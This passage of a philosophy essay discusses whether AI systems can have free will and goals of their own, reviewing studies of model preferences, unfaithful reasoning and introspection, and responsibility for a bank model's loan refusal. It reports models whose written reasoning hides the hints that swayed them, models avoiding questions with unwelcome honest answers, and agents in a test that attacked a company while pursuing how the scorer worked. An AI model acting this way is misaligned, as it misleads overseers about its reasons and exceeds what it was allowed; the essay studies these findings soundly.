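*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 critique from Sharif University, treats the chance to revise one's goals as central. It accepts List's conditions of intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control as necessary but not sufficient for free will. In its account, a system that meets them has only the first of three levels of freedom.

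| Level | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Functional autonomy | Pursuing fixed goals flexibly, without human intervention at each step |
| 2. Strong free will | Level 1, and the ability to revise ultimate goals in the light of values |
| 3. Moral responsibility | Level 2, and sensitivity to norms and reflective access to reasons |

The critique places today's language models and self-driving cars at level 1. It argues that nobody can revise an ultimate goal without caring about values, and that caring requires conscious experience and moral emotions such as guilt, pride and regret. In support, it cites experiments by Nahmias and colleagues on when people ascribe free will. The experiments may show that people connect free will with such emotions, but they don't show that revising a goal requires them. A system could drop a goal because it conflicted with several others, without feeling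 anything, and the critique needs to explain why this wouldn't count as revising a goal.

Revising an ultimate goal is also hard to define. Suppose the loan officer gives up her ambition because she comes to think it makes her unfair. Fairness then mattered more to her than ambition, so ambition wasn't her ultimate goal. If she gave up her ultimate goal without appealing to any other value, the change would look like an accident. According to the critique, revision meets Robert Kane's demand that a free agent be the ultimate source of her own ends, but the values that guide a revision also have a prior source.

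List's condition of causal control requires an agent's beliefs and intentions to make the difference to what the agent does. So another of the paper's objections seems mistaken, namely that he treats descriptions of agents as convenient summaries and leaves no room for values and reasons to affect lower-level processes.

List's likely answer has to be inferred from his general position. He could say that an officer who has never questioned the ambitions her parents gave her still chooses whether to approve a loan. Revising ultimate goals would then be a further achievement, which many free people never attempt. He could agree that responsibility requires more than his three conditions. The critique also warns of "algorithmic responsibility evasion", in which developers say that the system decided and they didn't. List could answer that one party's choice doesn't excuse another. If a manager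 trains an officer to refuse applicants from poor districts, both are answerable for the refusals. This reply seems to defend his account of choice successfully, but the critique can still maintain that nobody can sensibly blame today's models.

### Things that are up to an agent

Others doubt that a language model is enough of an agent for the question of ownership to arise. The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes such models as agents without intelligence. Van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that Floridi's notion of an agent is too broad. Floridi and Jeff Sanders count anything that changes its environment as an agent, and they accept that this definition doesn't distinguish a person from an earthquake.

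Van Lier takes a narrower notion from the philosopher Helen Steward, who holds that an agent is something that things can be "up to". An animal has to eat, but it is up to the animal when and how fast it eats and what route it takes to the food. Van Lier adds Edmund Husserl's idea of "indeterminate determinability". An agent's behaviour follows stable patterns that come from the kind of thing it is, its personal history and its surroundings, but the agent can always diverge from those patterns.

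A language model seems to fit this description, because its probabilities supply the pattern and the random draw supplies the divergence, but the divergence comes from the seed, so it isn't up to the model. Van Lier sees arguments on both sides and also asks whether the model can choose not to respond, whether it can settle anything without a prompt, and whether training on a body of text is enough for a personal history. Van Lier also regards chatbot text as a joint product, since a user has to write a suitable prompt and judge the result. That was a fair description of most use in 2023, but it fits less well when a model does a long task with little supervision.

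### What language models choose

Whether a model has goals of any kind is partly an empirical question. Many studies have asked models what they prefer, but a model can answer without having to act on its answer. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose.

In one experiment, models could choose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. Half the task types were tedious, such as sorting words into alphabetical order, and half were creative, such as writing metaphors. For the same amount of output, models usually chose the short version more often when the task was tedious. More capable models tended to show this pattern more strongly.

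In another experiment, each model chose which question to answer from each of 900 pairs. A model would typically choose a question from its top-ranked category over one from its bottom-ranked category 97% of the time. Nearly all the models ranked "leisure" questions highest. Wang and colleagues had produced these by letting models write freely and then working out which questions would elicit similar text. Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome.

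They also looked for cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Someone who chose like this would hardly have a settled preference. For questions, cycles were rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the frequency of cycles. For work tasks from various occupations, the evidence for this pattern was weaker. Without the models that strongly favoured an option because of its position on the page, the correlation was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

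Wang and colleagues call some of these preferences "emergent", because training doesn't obviously explain them. Companies want models that do tedious work, so they have little reason to train an aversion to it. But people often complain about tedious work in writing, and models learn from what people write. Wang and colleagues had no access to the models before their later training, so they couldn't test where the preferences came from. The leisure result may also partly reflect the experiment's design. A model that picks a question whose answer resembles its own free writing may only be producing the text its parameters make most probable.

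A preference that a model learned from human writing can still be its own, just as the loan officer's dislike of filing can be hers even if she learned it from her colleagues. It matters more whether the preference guides behaviour in other situations. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. They also cite Huang and colleagues, who found that models agree closely about values but often behave differently from what they say. Models have stable tendencies to choose some tasks over others, but it is less clear that these tendencies work like a person's goals, which affect many of the things she does.

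### Whether models can report their reasons

If a model's reasons explain its behaviour, the reasoning it writes before its answer may not reveal them all. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint led a model to change its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), also reports that models acknowledged planted hints in only a minority of cases. However, a model can answer a multiple-choice question without much written reasoning, so that reasoning may be a better guide on problems the model can solve only by working through them in writing.

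Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, studied self-reports more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He recorded the internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, then added it to a model while it was doing something else and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. In the capitals example, the model described an "overly intense, high-volume concept". The best model succeeded in only about 20% of trials, but production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. These results are better evidence than a model's statement that it is a language model, which it may make only because training taught it to.

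Researchers disagree about what such results show. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires a report to come from a representation of the internal state, not from a direct translation of the state into words. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that models can't reliably distinguish interference with their internal states from a manipulated prompt, so they may detect only that something is odd. *Latent Introspection* (2026) replies that a manipulated prompt also changes the internal states, and the model may just be confused about the source. In that paper's experiment, researchers injected a concept and removed it before asking the model about it. The visible conversation gave no clue, but under some prompts the model's answers still carried information about which concept had been injected.

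The results are less encouraging when researchers ask models for numerical ratings of their internal states. *Don't Ask* (2026) reports that changing a model's internal state changed its rating of that state as expected. But the rating was often more closely related to a different state than to the one asked about, and larger models did no better.

These experiments concern hints, injected concepts and ratings, so they are weak evidence about whether the bank's model could explain why it refused an applicant. People are also unreliable about their own reasons. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked volunteers which of two faces they found more attractive, then sometimes handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. The volunteers noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and often gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. A model's poor self-reports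 therefore don't show that it lacks goals of its own, but they do mean that the bank shouldn't rely on its explanation of a refusal. The bank could instead remove the missed payments from the application, run the model again and see whether the recommendation changes.

### A goal that nobody intended

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a test seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the test's scorer worked. Presumably nobody at OpenAI had intended them to have this goal. Since it belonged to nobody else, it might seem to be the agents' own.

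The fact that nobody intended a goal doesn't seem enough to make it the system's own. Nobody intended Natalie's murderous values either, and they don't seem to be hers. Training that rewards high scores might well produce an interest in how scorers work, and that goal would come from training just as much as an intended one would. Unintended goals do show that we can't infer a system's goals from its designers' plans.

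On a compatibilist view, whether a goal is a system's own depends on the part it plays in the system. Researchers could test whether the system pursues the goal across different tasks, whether the goal fits with its other goals, and whether the system drops the goal when it learns that pursuing it would harm someone. Whatever the designers intended, a goal that passed these tests would more plausibly be the system's own than one that appeared only under a particular prompt.

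### Who answers for the refusal

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create the responsibility gaps that Melnikova and Surov deny. A machine that changes its own rules as it learns may do things that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted, so neither seems to have had enough control to deserve the blame.

The bank's model doesn't keep learning once it is in use, but its developer may still be unable to predict or explain a particular refusal. This doesn't excuse the bank, which controlled whether to use the model. Someone who lets an untrained dog run loose in a park can't control whom it bites, but we still blame them for letting it loose. A gap in responsibility remains only when everybody took reasonable care and harm followed anyway. Even then, the law can require somebody to pay compensation without treating them as at fault.

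Whether a system can ever be responsible depends on the dispute about manipulation. If Hakli and Mäkelä are right, better capacities alone will never make a machine even partly responsible if its makers engineered its basic values. They also argue, in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), against the idea that people and robots could together form a morally responsible group. But if engineered agents can own their goals, a future model might share the blame with its developer, just as Plum in case 2 might share it with the neuroscientists. Tigard's *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities* (2021) raises the possibility that responsibility depends less on facts about the agent than on how others react to it, though a model with fixed parameters still couldn't learn from being blamed.

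A legislature can grant or refuse a machine legal personhood without settling whether the machine has goals of its own. In 2024 Utah passed a law that forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for artificial intelligence, as well as for plants, animals and bodies of water. Legislatures have long made companies legal persons, and they could do the same for machines. For the refused applicant, the practical difference would be whom she could sue. If she could sue only the model, the law would have to make somebody give it money or insurance, because otherwise it could not pay her anything.
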